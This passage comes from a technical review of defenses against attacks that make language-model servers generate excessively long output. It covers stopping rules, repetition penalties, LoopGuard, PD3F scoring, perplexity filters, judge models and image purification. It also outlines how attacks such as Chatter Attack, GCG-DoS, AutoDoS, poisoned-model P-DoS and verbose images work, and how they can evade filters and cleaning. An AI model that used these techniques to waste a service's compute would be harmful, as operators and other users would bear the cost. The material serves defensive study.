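Statistical stopping rules, such as the method called Conformal Thinking, limit how often early stopping does harm. Suppose a server tracks a reasoning model's confidence in its current answer and ends the reasoning once confidence passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs n problems with known answers and finds the share R on which early stopping turns a right answer into a wrong one. In one standard procedure, the operator picks the threshold that stops soonest while still satisfying

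(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected rate of such errors on new problems is then at most α, provided that the new problems come from the same source as the test problems and that a stricter threshold never causes more errors. With 1,000 test problems and α at 5 percent, early stopping may spoil at most 49 of the test answers.

This procedure limits errors but not the number of tokens, and its guarantee doesn't extend to attack prompts, which come from a different source. Some attacks also target the stopping signal directly. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts optimized partly to keep the model uncertain about each next token, so a rule that stops generation only when the model is confident may never stop it.

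Trained length control rewards a model for shorter answers or for answers close to a requested length. Training does not always prevent long output. In the Antidoom tests described earlier, the model stopped looping but often still ran to the token limit. Further training can also undo length control, as the P-DoS attack showed. An instruction to be brief needs no training, but the model may not follow it.

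### Repetition penalties and DRY

Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token used so far, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token recurs. The older "repetition penalty" divides the logit by a number slightly above 1. Common implementations multiply negative logits instead, because dividing −10 by 1.2 would raise it to −8.3 and make the token more likely. A stricter method, no-repeat n-gram blocking, forbids any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice.

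The three penalties act on single tokens, so they also discourage line breaks, speakers' names and common words that a good answer has to reuse. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a copy of an earlier passage. If the text ends with "let me check this" and the same words appeared earlier followed by "again", DRY lowers the logit of "again". The amount it subtracts is

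λβ^(n − L),

where n is the number of matching tokens, L is the shortest match that DRY penalizes, and λ and β set the strength. With λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, a four-token match subtracts about 2.5, which divides the token's odds by about 12. A ten-token match subtracts about 70, which makes the token practically impossible.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a copy of earlier text that was at least four or eight tokens long:

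| Method | Tokens extending a copy of 4 or more | Tokens extending a copy of 8 or more | Average length before a loop (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 6.9% | 100 |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% | 135 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 107 |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0% | 102 |

DRY reduced long copies far more than the three ordinary penalties did, although two of those penalties delayed the start of loops longer. Random changes to the logits, applied as often as DRY intervened, had almost no effect, so the benefit came from matching earlier text. DRY also roughly halved copying of four or more tokens in two larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

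DRY had little effect on normal answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, scores for conversation, general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within their usual variation. Blocking repeated n-grams lowered scores on the knowledge and mathematics tests by more than ten percentage points each. In a blind comparison of formatting, people preferred DRY's answers in 64 percent of cases and answers generated with a repetition penalty in 8 percent. DRY increased latency by less than 3 percent, even with 128K tokens of text.

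DRY protects formatting with a list of "sequence breakers", which typically includes line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalizes these tokens, and it stops matching when it reaches one. An attacker can exploit both rules. One version of the LoopLLM attack described earlier makes the model repeat a single asterisk, which DRY would ignore if that token were on the list. Output that repeats "Volans" on every line would get only a weak penalty, because each line break resets the match.

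Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on nine kinds of prompt, none of which was an output-inflation attack. The LingoLoop attack described earlier withstood ordinary repetition penalties. DRY also doesn't raise the logit of the end token, so a model may leave a loop and continue with different text until it reaches the cap. This makes DRY better suited to improving answers that loop by accident than to limiting output length.

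### LoopGuard

*LoopGuard*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), changes the KV cache instead of the logits. They argue that loops sustain themselves because parts of the model attend mainly to the most recent repeated text. Each new copy adds similar entries to the cache, which makes another copy more likely. Some servers save memory by keeping only the entries that receive the most attention, which can make the loop worse because everything else is discarded.

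LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: fewer than 20 percent of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12 percent of its size, and the model gives its top choice a probability above 90 percent for at least six steps in a row. It intervenes if at least two signs are present and a further check confirms that the repetition is continuing.

LoopGuard then removes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text, and some of the recent text that wasn't part of the loop. Generation continues from this smaller cache. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps even less of the recent text.

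Xu and colleagues tested this on two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using prompts designed to cause loops. Their test set is called LoopBench, but it is not the one by Duan and colleagues described earlier. Output stopped at 2,500 tokens, and except in the full-cache tests, each method could keep at most 1,024 tokens in the cache:

| Task and model | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, LoopGuard | Average length, full cache | Average length, LoopGuard |
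|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| Data extraction, Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Repeated self-correction, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Repeated self-correction, Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

The loop rates make the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. An output counted as a loop only if it was repetitive and at least 2,480 tokens long, so one that repeated itself and then stopped at 1,400 didn't count. The 41 to 47 percent fall in average length is a better measure of the computation saved. Most interventions came between 800 and 1,300 tokens, so a server that stopped generating at the first warning would often have saved a little more.

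On ordinary questions that required combining facts from several documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100 and the full cache scored 50.5, which suggests that LoopGuard does little harm when no loop occurs. A false alarm could do more damage, because the model would lose most of a long source document and might continue with a plausible but wrong answer. The first 32 tokens may not cover the instructions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard also won't recognize repetition in different words.

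### How PD3F scores requests and users

While DRY and LoopGuard respond to the text of a single answer, PD3F (the Pluggable and Dynamic DoS-Defense Framework) uses the resources consumed by each finished request to decide how to treat that user's later requests. Gu and colleagues point out that an attack can leave the quality of the answer unchanged, so timing and resource use are worth tracking.

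*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) records five measurements for each request: total running time, peak memory use, peak processor use, prompt length and output length. It combines these into two indices that compare the request with the average for past legitimate requests.

The consumption index measures how much work the request took. If T₀, G₀ and N₀ are the averages for legitimate requests, the index is

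I_c = √(T² + G² + N²) / √(T₀² + G₀² + N₀²).

The tendency index, I_t, measures how similar the request's pattern of resource use is to the average pattern, whatever its overall size. It is the correlation between the request's values of T, M, P and N and the corresponding averages, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the average legitimate request takes 10 seconds and uses 20 GB of memory and 90 percent of the processor, with a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer. A request for a report has the same prompt length, peak memory and processor use, but takes 80 seconds and produces 4,000 tokens. Its consumption index is 7.9 and its tendency index is 0.99. The formulas don't put seconds, percentages and tokens on a common scale, so output length accounts for nearly all of the consumption index. An attack with the same five measurements would get the same indices.

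PD3F treats an index as abnormal if it lies too far outside the middle half of past legitimate values. If Q₁ and Q₃ mark the ends of that middle half, the normal range is

Q₁ − λ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + λ(Q₃ − Q₁),

where a larger λ makes the range wider. The result changes the user's score, S, which starts at S₀:

| Event | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| Both indices are normal | Add γ/I_c |
| One index is normal | Subtract γ |
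| Both indices are abnormal | Subtract γI_c |
| The user has gone unserved for a long time | Add δγ, up to S₀ |

The constant γ sets the size of the changes, and δ is at most 1. A user can't save up unlimited credit, because a score above a fixed multiple of S₀ drops to S₀ − γ.

PD3F gives each user a separate queue, and in each round the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores. The fair scheduler described earlier counts only the tokens each account has received, while PD3F also penalizes unusual patterns of use. Both can delay a user's requests without rejecting them.

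### The soft limit and the end token

The score also sets a soft limit, the length at which PD3F starts pushing the model to finish. If L_max is the longest output the server allows and L_min is twice the average legitimate length, the soft limit is

L_u = L_min + (S/S₀)(L_max − L_min).

If the average length is 500 tokens, the maximum is 8,192 and the user has half the initial score, the soft limit is 1,000 + 0.5 × 7,192 = 4,596 tokens. A new user has the full initial score, so the soft limit equals the maximum and a new account's first attack runs as long as it would without PD3F. The formula also has no lower bound, so an operator would need to add a minimum. In this example, the soft limit becomes negative once the score falls below about −14 percent of its initial value.

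Past the soft limit, PD3F changes the logit of the end token. Let k be the number of tokens since the limit, l the end token's logit, and d the average gap so far between the highest logit and the end token's. Let r be a repetition term, which grows with the count of the most frequent token since the limit. The published formula for the new logit is

l′ = (ηd − d/k)(l + r),

where η controls the strength. Because the formula multiplies, its effect depends on whether the end token's logit is positive or negative. The table leaves out r and uses d = 20 and η = 1/8, one of the values in the paper:

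| Tokens past the soft limit | Multiplier | New logit if l = −10 | New logit if l = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.5 | 175 | −87.5 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | −20 | 10 |

If l is −10, the highest logit is about 10. The formula raises the end token's logit to 175 at the first step past the limit, so the answer stops immediately, even mid-sentence. If the output continued for 40 tokens, the formula would lower the end token's logit to −20, making stopping less likely than with no defense. If l is 5, the highest logit is about 25. Stopping is almost impossible at first, and even after 40 tokens the end token's logit reaches only 10. The repetition term can eventually overcome these problems, but only if a token repeats often enough.

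The formula is unreliable because the sign of a logit has no meaning on its own. Adding the same number to every logit can turn a negative logit positive without changing any of the probabilities. The conference version of the paper has the same formula as the preprint. In its plots, outputs with a soft limit of 1,000 tokens ended close to that limit, so the released code may calculate something different from the formula. An operator should check the code before using it.

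Adding to the logit would avoid the problem. For example,

l′ = l + r + 0.2k

would close a gap of 20 after 100 tokens even without repetition. The answer would often end sooner and at a natural point, because the gap is usually smaller at the end of a sentence. An attack that doubled the gap to 40 would gain only about another 100 tokens. Since the added amount keeps growing, this version comes close to enforced termination, though a hard cap should remain as a backup.

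### PD3F's own results

Zhang and colleagues tested six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models against three attacks: AutoDoS, which uses prompts in ordinary language; GCG-DoS, which uses optimized nonsense text; and P-DoS. The average F1 score for recognizing attacks was 0.97 for AutoDoS and 0.99 for the other two.

The paper also reports a "false prediction rate", the share of PD3F's flags that were wrong. It was between 5 and 7 percent on Mistral and below 1 percent on the other models. This rate is different from the share of legitimate requests that PD3F flagged, and it would be higher on a service where attacks are rarer than in the test. The legitimate requests came from five sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge, common sense, science and programming, which usually need short answers.

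In the main server test, ten legitimate users and two attackers each sent five requests, with output capped at 4,096 tokens. Under the AutoDoS attack, PD3F served legitimate requests at a rate up to nearly 500 percent higher than first-come, first-served scheduling did. Across the models, it cut total processing time to nearly half.

Both parts of the method contributed to this result. On Llama 70B under AutoDoS, turning off the change to the end token raised total time from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds. Replacing the score-based scheduler with simple turn-taking cut throughput for legitimate requests by about two thirds.

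Zhang and colleagues had the server process only one request at a time to make the defense as effective as possible, so one long attack blocked every other user. With continuous batching, the defense would probably help much less.

PD3F can also slow a service that isn't under attack. The table shows how long each model took to process 50 legitimate requests:

| Model | First-come, first-served (seconds) | PD3F (seconds) | Change |
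|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 413 | 351 | −15% |
| Llama 70B | 4,750 | 7,916 | +67% |
| Mistral 7B | 441 | 465 | +5% |
| Qwen 7B | 532 | 483 | −9% |
| Qwen 14B | 870 | 721 | −17% |
| Qwen 72B | 3,815 | 3,070 | −20% |

With PD3F, Llama 70B took an extra 63 seconds per request, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the defense preserves normal performance. Calculating the scores and sorting the queue took less than 0.01 seconds, so the extra time came from generation. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Differences in answer length from run to run may account for some of it, and for some of the improvements on other models.

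Accuracy on ordinary questions was also mixed. Averaged over three question sets, it rose from 62 to 72 percent on Llama 8B and fell by 4 points on both Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. Each set had only 100 questions, so changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### An independent test against Chatter Attack

Miao and colleagues tested PD3F and two brevity methods against Chatter Attack, their own attack on reasoning models. The attack adds about 20 seemingly nonsensical tokens before a question, chosen so that the model starts with a phrase such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist" and then keeps returning to it. The model doubts and reworks its answer in new words, so there is little exact repetition for a detector to find.

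The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with an output cap of 16,384 tokens. One defense, Chain of Draft (CoD), asks the model to keep each reasoning step very short. Miao and colleagues describe another, CCoT, as a prompt that asks for concise output. However, they cite a paper on compressing reasoning into numerical vectors, so it isn't certain which method they used. The results on three sets of mathematics questions were:

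| Condition | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MathQA: tokens | MathQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99.4% | 1,271 | 92.5% | 411 | 52.3% |
| Attack, no defense | 13,346 | 70.4% | 9,578 | 16.4% | 7,429 | 27.3% |
| Attack, CCoT | 7,809 | 25.3% | 8,281 | 6.8% | 3,913 | 15.2% |
| Attack, CoD | 5,088 | 34.6% | 4,819 | 7.3% | 3,331 | 24.5% |
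| Attack, PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9% | 5,092 | 14.9% | 4,529 | 22.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the defenses shortened output under attack by 41 to 62 percent. Even with CoD, the best of the three, answers were 12 times their normal length. The margins of error for CoD and PD3F overlap, so the test doesn't clearly show which one shortens output more.

All three defenses also reduced accuracy under attack. Miao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy without a defense mainly to output reaching the cap before the model gave a result. If that were the only cause, shorter output should have restored some accuracy, but accuracy fell further. The defenses apparently ended or compressed the reasoning without bringing the model back to the question. A user who unknowingly submits a planted prompt would therefore pay less but get a worse answer. The paper doesn't report how the defenses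 affect answers when there is no attack.

PD3F did much worse here than in its original evaluation. It reduced average output only from 1,159 to 1,052 tokens, well within the margin of error, against an older attack that makes a model repeat a greeting and belongs to the same family as GCG-DoS. Miao and colleagues don't report the user scores or soft limits they used. If each request came from a user with a full score, PD3F would hardly have intervened.

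Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, worked about as well as CCoT. An increase from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced output under attack on GSM8K from 13,346 to 8,356 tokens, and accuracy rose from 70 to 74 percent. The attack's prompts were optimized for one model, and the added randomness seems to make the model more likely to escape their effect. However, an attacker could optimize prompts for the higher temperature.

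The attack also affects large commercial models. A version that doesn't need access to the weights raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average output on GSM8K from 240 to 2,860 tokens. On three harder sets of tasks, output rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. Miao and colleagues didn't test the defenses on this model.

### Tests of ordinary server defenses

Miao and colleagues also ran a simulated service for 50 minutes, with a new request every two to four seconds. One request in ten was an attack. The attacker had 20 accounts and five network addresses, and there were 200 legitimate accounts. They tested each defense separately:

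| Defense | Requests running at once | Cache memory in use | Time to first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22 | 79 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40 | 60 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30 | 71 |
| Rate limits for each user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 43 | 56 |
| Adjustable batch size | 13.9 | 13.1% | 39 | 58 |
| Priority for trusted accounts | 15.6 | 14.0% | 27 | 56 |
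| Spending cap, many accounts | 15.6 | 15.9% | 54 | 46 |
| Account throttling, one account | 10.2 | 10.5% | 42 | 55 |
| Account throttling, many accounts | 14.3 | 14.1% | 44 | 53 |
| Address blocking, one address | 7.4 | 7.6% | 37 | 60 |
| Address blocking, many addresses | 19.3 | 18.7% | 44 | 53 |
| Repetition detector | 9.1 | 9.2% | 40 | 59 |
| A second model that judges the reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31 | 68 |
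| Early termination | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68 | 44 |

As Miao and colleagues conclude, no defense fully removes the attack's effect. But the output cap removed about three quarters of the increase in running requests, even though it was generous, at about 19 times the normal length of a GSM8K answer. The server never came close to running out of memory, so the attack mostly wasted computation and caused only small delays for other users.

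The account limits failed partly because they were too loose. The attack spread about 100 requests over 20 accounts, so each account sent about five, one every ten minutes. Each answer was 10,000 to 15,000 tokens long, so an account averaged at most 1,500 tokens a minute, while the limit was 10,000. Five answers also stayed below the spending cap, which allowed about 100,000 tokens. A lower hourly quota could have restricted these accounts without changing the per-minute limit.

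The repetition detector fired only ten times and caught fewer than 5 percent of attacks. The second model, which checked each answer for excessive reasoning, missed up to 65.6 percent. Both ran only after the server had generated the whole answer, and both blocked an account for ten minutes after three flagged answers. They could therefore prevent later attacks but couldn't save the computation used on the first ones.

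The result for early termination is hard to believe. This defense stopped requests when their output became too long or contained too many signs of self-doubt, yet more requests were running than with no defense. Miao and colleagues say that later attacks took up the freed capacity, but the average number of running requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. With one arrival every three seconds, 26 running requests imply an average of 78 seconds each, compared with 52 seconds without the defense. Stopping requests early should shorten that time. Automatic retries or a fault in the test could explain the increase, so the result is weak evidence against early termination in general.

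### Answers that are long for good reason

PD3F's tests provide little evidence of how it affects users who need long answers. An appendix sorts requests by their two indices and sets aside a region for legitimate requests that produce somewhat longer text, but none of the test requests fell into that region. The appendix's sample answers to legitimate requests are 201 to 506 tokens long.

The formulas suggest that such users could have their output cut short. Suppose a user starts with a score of 10, γ is 1, and the user requests the 4,000-token report from the earlier example. If PD3F judges both indices abnormal, the score falls by 7.9 to 2.1. With an average length of 500 and a maximum of 8,192, the soft limit for the next request is about 2,500 tokens, so a second report of the same length would end well before it was complete. If only one index is abnormal, the score falls to 9 and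 the second report would finish. Whether the user is affected therefore depends heavily on the width of the normal range.

Comparing each request with others for the same task would reduce this problem, because a long translation would count as normal for a translation service. The operator could also apply the soft limit only when the server is short of capacity. Both changes help honest users more than they help an attacker who sends long requests to a busy general chatbot.

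An answer cut short by raising the end token's logit also looks complete to software, because it normally produces the same signal as a natural ending. An output cap produces a different signal. A user could therefore receive half of a contract translation with no warning. The server should record when it changed the logit and mark the answer as shortened, so that the user can ask for the rest.

Brevity prompts conflict with requests for detail, so an operator should not add them to every request. They make more sense for short factual questions, where a long answer is rarely useful. Rules that count words such as "wait" and "but" may interrupt difficult reasoning, because a model also uses these words when it checks its work.

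DRY can cause errors in tasks that require exact copying. If a user asks for a contract with one date changed, almost every correct token continues a passage from the prompt, and the penalty grows until the model picks a different word. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY reduced copying on prompts that asked for exact reproduction and count this as an improvement, but their measure treats loops and correct copies the same. The operator should therefore check copied text against the original before turning DRY on for such tasks.

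## Screening and cleaning prompts and images

The server can also reject or alter a suspicious prompt or image before generation starts. Stopping an attack at this point avoids nearly all the computation it would cause, but the server has to detect the attack from the input alone. As explained earlier, input filters can't reliably protect a poisoned model.

### Perplexity filters

Many attacks on language models use nonsense text produced by an optimization program. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), Geiping, Stein and colleagues searched for the 64 tokens most likely to make Llama 2 answer with "Hello There" repeated 24 times. Once the model starts repeating the phrase, it tends to continue. Its answers averaged 6,019 tokens under attack, compared with 128 normally.

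A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects prompts above a threshold. A small model can calculate the score quickly because it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

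In an appendix to the PD3F paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of ordinary requests and three kinds of attack: GCG-DoS, AutoDoS and P-DoS. Geiping and colleagues developed the GCG-DoS type of attack. AutoDoS, introduced in *Crabs* (2024), writes fluent prompts without needing the target model's weights. P-DoS relies on a poisoned model.

| Model | Ordinary requests | GCG-DoS | AutoDoS | P-DoS |
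|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 14.6 | 5,104 | 3.4 | 249 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6 | 843 | 3.4 | 287 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.6 | 17,212 | 3.6 | 197 |

A threshold of 100 would separate the average scores for GCG-DoS and P-DoS from those for ordinary requests. The filter flags high scores, and the paper's main comparison counts both attacks as caught, although according to the appendix such high scores make the filter ineffective. The P-DoS result applies only to the tested prompts, since an attacker could choose a more ordinary trigger.

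AutoDoS prompts have lower perplexity than ordinary requests, so a filter that rejects only high-perplexity prompts will miss them. The operator could also reject prompts with unusually low perplexity, but this could block legitimate requests that contain standard contract clauses or well-known quotations, which are also easy to predict. An attacker could get past this second check by adding misspellings or unusual names to raise a prompt's perplexity.

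Nonsense text can also escape a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt. If an attacker adds 64 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to 1,000 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 15, the prompt's overall perplexity is only about 21. Scoring each short stretch of text separately avoids this problem, but it also makes false alarms more likely for serial numbers, encoded data and languages the scoring model knows poorly. The operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving flagged prompts a low output cap instead of rejecting them.

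### Rewriting the prompt

An optimized nonsense prompt usually depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so changing a few words or characters may stop it from working. Another defense is to have one model paraphrase the prompt and send only the paraphrase to the main model. Neither method should have much effect on a fluent request for long output, because a good paraphrase preserves the request.

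Zhang and colleagues tested both methods, along with two that ask a model to look for signs of an attack. Each cell gives the success rates on Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, in that order:

| Defense | GCG-DoS | AutoDoS | P-DoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the prompt | 100%, 80%, 100% | 0%, 40%, 50% | 0%, 20%, 0% |
| Rewriting the prompt | 100%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 20%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
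| A model judges the prompt | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| A model judges the answer | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20%, 0%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

As expected, small changes worked well against GCG-DoS and poorly against AutoDoS. Rewriting was less consistent. It failed completely against GCG-DoS on Mistral but worked against 80 percent of AutoDoS prompts on Qwen. For these two methods, the researchers scored each prompt from 0 to 100 and used 80 as the threshold for an attack, but the appendix doesn't explain how they calculated the score. All the attack results are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests small samples.

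In the same test, the defenses had rates of 98 to 100 percent on a "baseline" set. The appendix doesn't define these rates, but if they are the share of ordinary requests correctly accepted, the defenses caused almost no false alarms. However, the paper's legitimate requests rarely needed long answers.

Rewriting can be expensive because the rewriting model has to generate the whole prompt again. For a 10,000-token document, that costs 20 cents in output at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, as much as 25 normal answers of 400 tokens. The rewriting model may also get stuck in a loop on the attack text, so it needs its own output cap. Changing even one word can damage program code, a quotation or a contract. The server can avoid this by rewriting only the instruction and not the attachments, but it will then miss nonsense hidden in them.

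### Asking a model to judge the request

Judging the prompt was the only method in the table that caught every AutoDoS attack. The judge reads the prompt and decides whether it looks like an attempt to waste resources, so it catches fluent prompts that a perplexity filter misses. Judging the answer comes too late to save the resources used to generate it.

Other attacks get past judges easily. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, the attack on reasoning models described earlier, evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time when a detector checked its prompts, 98.7 percent when one checked its output, and 98.4 percent when the two were combined. They caution that these results apply only to the detectors tested. Still, the results show that perfect detection of AutoDoS gives little assurance about other attacks.

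A judge also adds to the cost of every legitimate request. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 1.2 cents for a 1,000-token prompt and a 400-token answer, and using it to judge the prompt first adds 0.4 cents, or about a third. A smaller judge would cost less but might miss more attacks. Attackers can also target the judge. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that trap safety models in long reasoning, so the operator should limit the judge's output to a few tokens and turn off its reasoning where possible.

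Even an accurate judge can detect only pointless tasks, such as writing every number up to a million in words. If someone asks for a translation of a 300-page manual, the judge can't determine whether they need it.

### NaturalSloth and ordinary language

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalSloth*, studied attacks that ask for impractical and meaningless tasks in ordinary language. They started with examples that people had written or selected, then used several AI agents to produce more varied versions with the same malicious purpose. These requests consistently caused excessive output in a wide range of commercial and open models.

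Similar requests were much less effective in 2024, producing fewer than 2,000 tokens on average in the tests by Gao, Pang and colleagues described earlier. Newer models have higher output limits and may also be more willing to complete long tasks. Chen and colleagues found that the attack became stronger when they combined it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals.

Chen and colleagues also report significant limitations in existing defenses and call for ones designed for requests of this kind. This result is unsurprising, because a perplexity filter can't detect requests in ordinary wording, and paraphrasing a request preserves its task. A judge may notice that the task is meaningless, but an attacker can substitute a plausible one, such as writing a detailed report on a real subject. An output cap or token quota still limits the cost of such a request.

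### Predicting output length

A server can also estimate how long an answer will be before generating it. Protect AI's *detecting resource draining prompts* describes an attempt to use such estimates as an early warning of denial-of-service attacks. The company, which sells security products for AI systems, collected prompts and their responses to train and test models that predict response length from the prompt alone.

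Rejecting every request with a long predicted answer would block mostly legitimate users, because legitimate requests for long answers can far outnumber attacks. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks and 1 percent of the rest need more than 8,000 tokens, about 91 percent of the requests flagged at that length will be legitimate, even if every length prediction is correct. Most repetition flags can be wrong for the same reason.

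The server can instead use the prediction to set an output cap for each request. If the predictor predicts a 200-token answer, for example, the server might allow 1,000 tokens. This can work even when the predictor doesn't detect an attack. If it predicts a short answer to optimized nonsense, the low cap still limits the output. But the cap will also cut off legitimate answers that are much longer than predicted.

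For requests that need more than the default cap, the application can show the predicted length and ask the user to confirm it. This gives users a chance to notice when a planted document has made their request much larger, but it doesn't stop direct attackers, who can confirm the length themselves. The server should enforce the predicted limit itself. TALE, a method that Gu and colleagues review, only states the limit in the prompt.

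An altered image can't affect a length predictor that reads only the user's typed text. A request for a one-sentence caption will get a low output cap whatever the image contains. But a request such as "do what this page says" gives too little information for a useful prediction, so the server would need to use its default cap.

### How image cleaning works

In attacks such as verbose images, researchers usually limit how much the attack can change each color value, which ranges from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8, written as 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Input purification alters the image again before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attack pattern while keeping the visible content.

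JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, ranging from smooth to finely detailed. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for finer detail. If the step is 40, any strength between −20 and 20 becomes zero, so a weak, finely detailed attack pattern can disappear.

Resizing can remove fine patterns by averaging neighboring pixels. If an attack raises two pixels by 8 and lowers the two beside them by 8, averaging all four cancels the changes. Adding noise masks the attack pattern with random changes, so an attack that depends on precise pixel values may fail.

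Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The result should look like a natural photograph without the attack pattern. Too little noise may leave the pattern intact, while too much erases real detail that the diffusion model may fill in incorrectly. Some purifiers work on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. Gu and colleagues describe one for vision-language models, but it is meant to prevent wrong answers, not long ones.

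### Tests on images that lengthen output

No one yet knows whether any of these methods stops verbose images. Gu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes the question as untested. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger image attack, the Verbose-Text Induction Attack (VTIA), but didn't test any defense against it.

VTIA first trains a language model to write text that makes the target produce long answers. It then alters an image so that the target's internal representation of the image resembles its representation of that text. The attacker needs the weights of the parts that process images but not those of the language component. Luo and colleagues tested 100 photographs on each of four models, with a cap of 1,024 tokens:

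| Model | Original image | Original with random noise | Verbose image | VTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 158 | 145 | 809 | 1,024 |
| LLaVA | 108 | 109 | 519 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 11 | 1,004 | 1,014 |
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 8 | 933 | 1,024 |

The values are average output lengths in tokens. On three models, every VTIA image produced output that reached the length cap. The researchers added random noise only to the original photographs, not to the attack images, so the results don't show whether noise works as a defense.

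Another experiment suggests how thorough cleaning may need to be. Luo and colleagues varied the largest change allowed to each color value, apparently using InstructBLIP:

| Largest change | Average output (tokens) | Answers over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 380 | 36% |
| 4/255 | 793 | 77% |
| 8/255 | 1,014 | 99% |
| 16/255 | 1,024 | 100% |

Even changes of at most 2/255 made more than a third of the answers run past 1,000 tokens, so a purifier that only weakened an attack might leave much of its effect. This comparison isn't exact, because Luo and colleagues optimized a new pattern for each limit. Cleaning leaves a damaged version of the original pattern, which could be less effective than a new one of the same strength.

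Some attacks need larger changes to the image. Hidden Tail failed at 8/255 and worked far better at 64/255. Changes of that size are easier to see, but they may also be more likely to survive light compression.

### Evidence from other vision systems

Researchers have tested image cleaning more directly on object detectors. The four attacks described earlier fill an image with false detections. *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) examined them under realistic conditions and concluded that such attacks have very limited practical effect.

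Gu and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning the images. One was PDM-Pure, a general-purpose diffusion purifier. On a small detector called YOLOv8n, the four attacks produced between 152 and 300 boxes, and PDM-Pure cut the number to 5 for each attack. Ordinary images also produced 5 boxes after purification, but they appear to have produced 6 without any defense, so cleaning may have removed a genuine detection. On two other detectors, PDM-Pure left 4 or 5 boxes.

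JPEG compression did almost as well on YOLOv8n, although one attack still left 55 boxes, and another left 64 on a newer detector. These results count boxes, not processing time, but cleaning happens before detection, so fewer false boxes probably meant less work. In a separate test that measured time, resizing the input cut the time spent removing duplicates by about 90 percent on an attacked detector.

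The results on object detectors give some reason to try JPEG compression and diffusion purification on vision-language models, although the two kinds of model respond to altered images differently. An output-inflation attack might be easier to disrupt because it has to keep a model generating for hundreds or thousands of steps. But an attack that pushes the model into a loop may need to influence only the beginning of the answer, after which the repeated text keeps the loop going. The tests on detectors can't show which effect matters more.

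### How attackers can get around cleaning

None of the attacks in the detector study accounted for the cleaning step. Gu and colleagues tested attacks that did, using the system described earlier in which small devices send difficult images to a cloud model. They tried twelve preprocessing methods, including JPEG compression, random noise, resizing and smoothing filters. Against all twelve, the attacks made the system send at least 99.8 percent of images to the cloud, compared with about 46 percent without an attack or preprocessing.

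An attacker who knows the cleaning method can include it in the calculation. Let x be the original image, δ the changes the attacker makes and T the cleaning step. The attacker looks for changes that minimize

L(T(x + δ)), with every change no larger than ε,

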